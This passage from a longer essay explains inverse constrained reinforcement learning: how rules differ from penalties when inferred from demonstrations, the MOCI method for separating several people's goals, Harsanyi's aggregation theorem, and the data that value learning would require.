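Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to learn such commitments as rules instead of rewards. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, most methods assume that the observer already knows the reward function and looks for what the demonstrator treats as forbidden. They alternate between two steps:

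1. Find the best policy under the rules inferred so far.
2. If this policy goes somewhere the demonstrator never goes, add a rule against it and return to step 1.

Suppose a driver's shortest route is worth 10 but crosses a private yard, and the next best route is worth 9. The driver takes the longer route on all ten trips. Under a softmax choice model with β = 1, the probability of this is about two in a million, but it is certain if the driver treats the yard as off limits.

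A penalty of 1.5 points for entering the yard would also make the longer route the best one. Liu and colleagues use a case like this to show how a rule and a penalty can lead to different choices. If roadworks reduce the value of the longer route to 8, a machine that learned the penalty scores the route through the yard at 8.5 and takes it, while a machine that learned the rule still takes the longer route. The original trips can't show which of these the driver would want.

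Many sets of rules can also fit the same trips, because the driver might consider any unvisited place forbidden. Most methods therefore favour the smallest set of rules that explains the detours. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations. It tests its own method on a real robot arm, but Liu and colleagues found that most tests in the field use simulations.

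A rule inferred in this way is not necessarily an obligation. The driver may avoid the yard out of respect for its owner or fear of the dog. People also break obligations, so a method that infers rules only from what nobody ever does would miss Dan's duty to his sister, because he failed to fulfil it.

### Several people with different goals

A reward function fitted to several people's demonstrations mixes their goals and may describe none of them. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) separates people's differing goals from the rules they share. Its method, MOCI, starts with a guess at the reward weights of each type of person. It calculates the probability that each path came from each type, and uses these probabilities to refit the weights by maximum entropy. It then forbids an unvisited state if doing so makes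 everyone's paths noticeably more probable, and repeats the process.

They tested MOCI on 20 unlabelled paths through a small grid, half from a simulated walker who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. Neither could enter water. MOCI recovered both preferences and the ban on water, but it also inferred bans on some harmless squares that neither walker had visited. Its mean squared error on the rules was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single goal.

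This lead probably did not come mainly from separating the walkers. In 50 further runs, MOCI's error was 0.023 with two types allowed and 0.027 with only one, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. MOCI also needs the number of types as an input.

Suppose the inference works perfectly, and a council that can build only one path has to choose between turf and gravel. The council knows that one walker wants grass and the other wants rocks, but not whose wish should count for more. The fitted weights can't settle this. If the weights for the walker who wants rocks are twice as large, that walker may care twice as much or may choose more consistently. The ban on water doesn't help either, since it allows both surfaces.

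Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining people's preferences. If everyone maximises expected utility, and a machine does so too and respects every unanimous preference, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so choosing equal ones is a moral decision, as is choosing which preferences to add up. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories. Adding up enjoyment favours building it, but asking people what would be right overall might not. Another option is to give copyright holders a veto.

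Their answer to such conflicts is negotiated standards. *Position* (2026), which also rejects matching AI to preferences, objects that people with harmful values may negotiate standards that endorse those values. It would first set a non-negotiable minimum, and accepts that this excludes a vast range of people's actual preferences.

### What data would be needed

*Data for IRL* lists what an observer would have to collect. The records should cover many situations, because people weigh values differently in different ones. Social media posts alone would not be enough. Values also change, and people today wouldn't want a machine that followed the values of 1522, so the collection could never stop. The records should be long enough to include the end of a plan and come from people with very different lives. The records also need to include the right features. In one of the post's simulations,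 an agent had to fetch a key before it could open a chest. The data didn't record whether the agent had the key, so maximum entropy IRL inferred some reward along the way.

For Dan, this means records of months of evenings, including some when his phone was out of reach. The records would also need to show what he believed at the time, what he had promised, and what he said about it afterwards.

One commenter on the post thought that variation between situations was a minor obstacle. The commenter considered the main obstacles to be that people plan badly and know less than the machine does, and thought comparisons between options may be better evidence than demonstrations. Christiano's table supports the first of these points, because even though it already contains everything Dan would say about his mistakes, someone still has to decide when to believe him.
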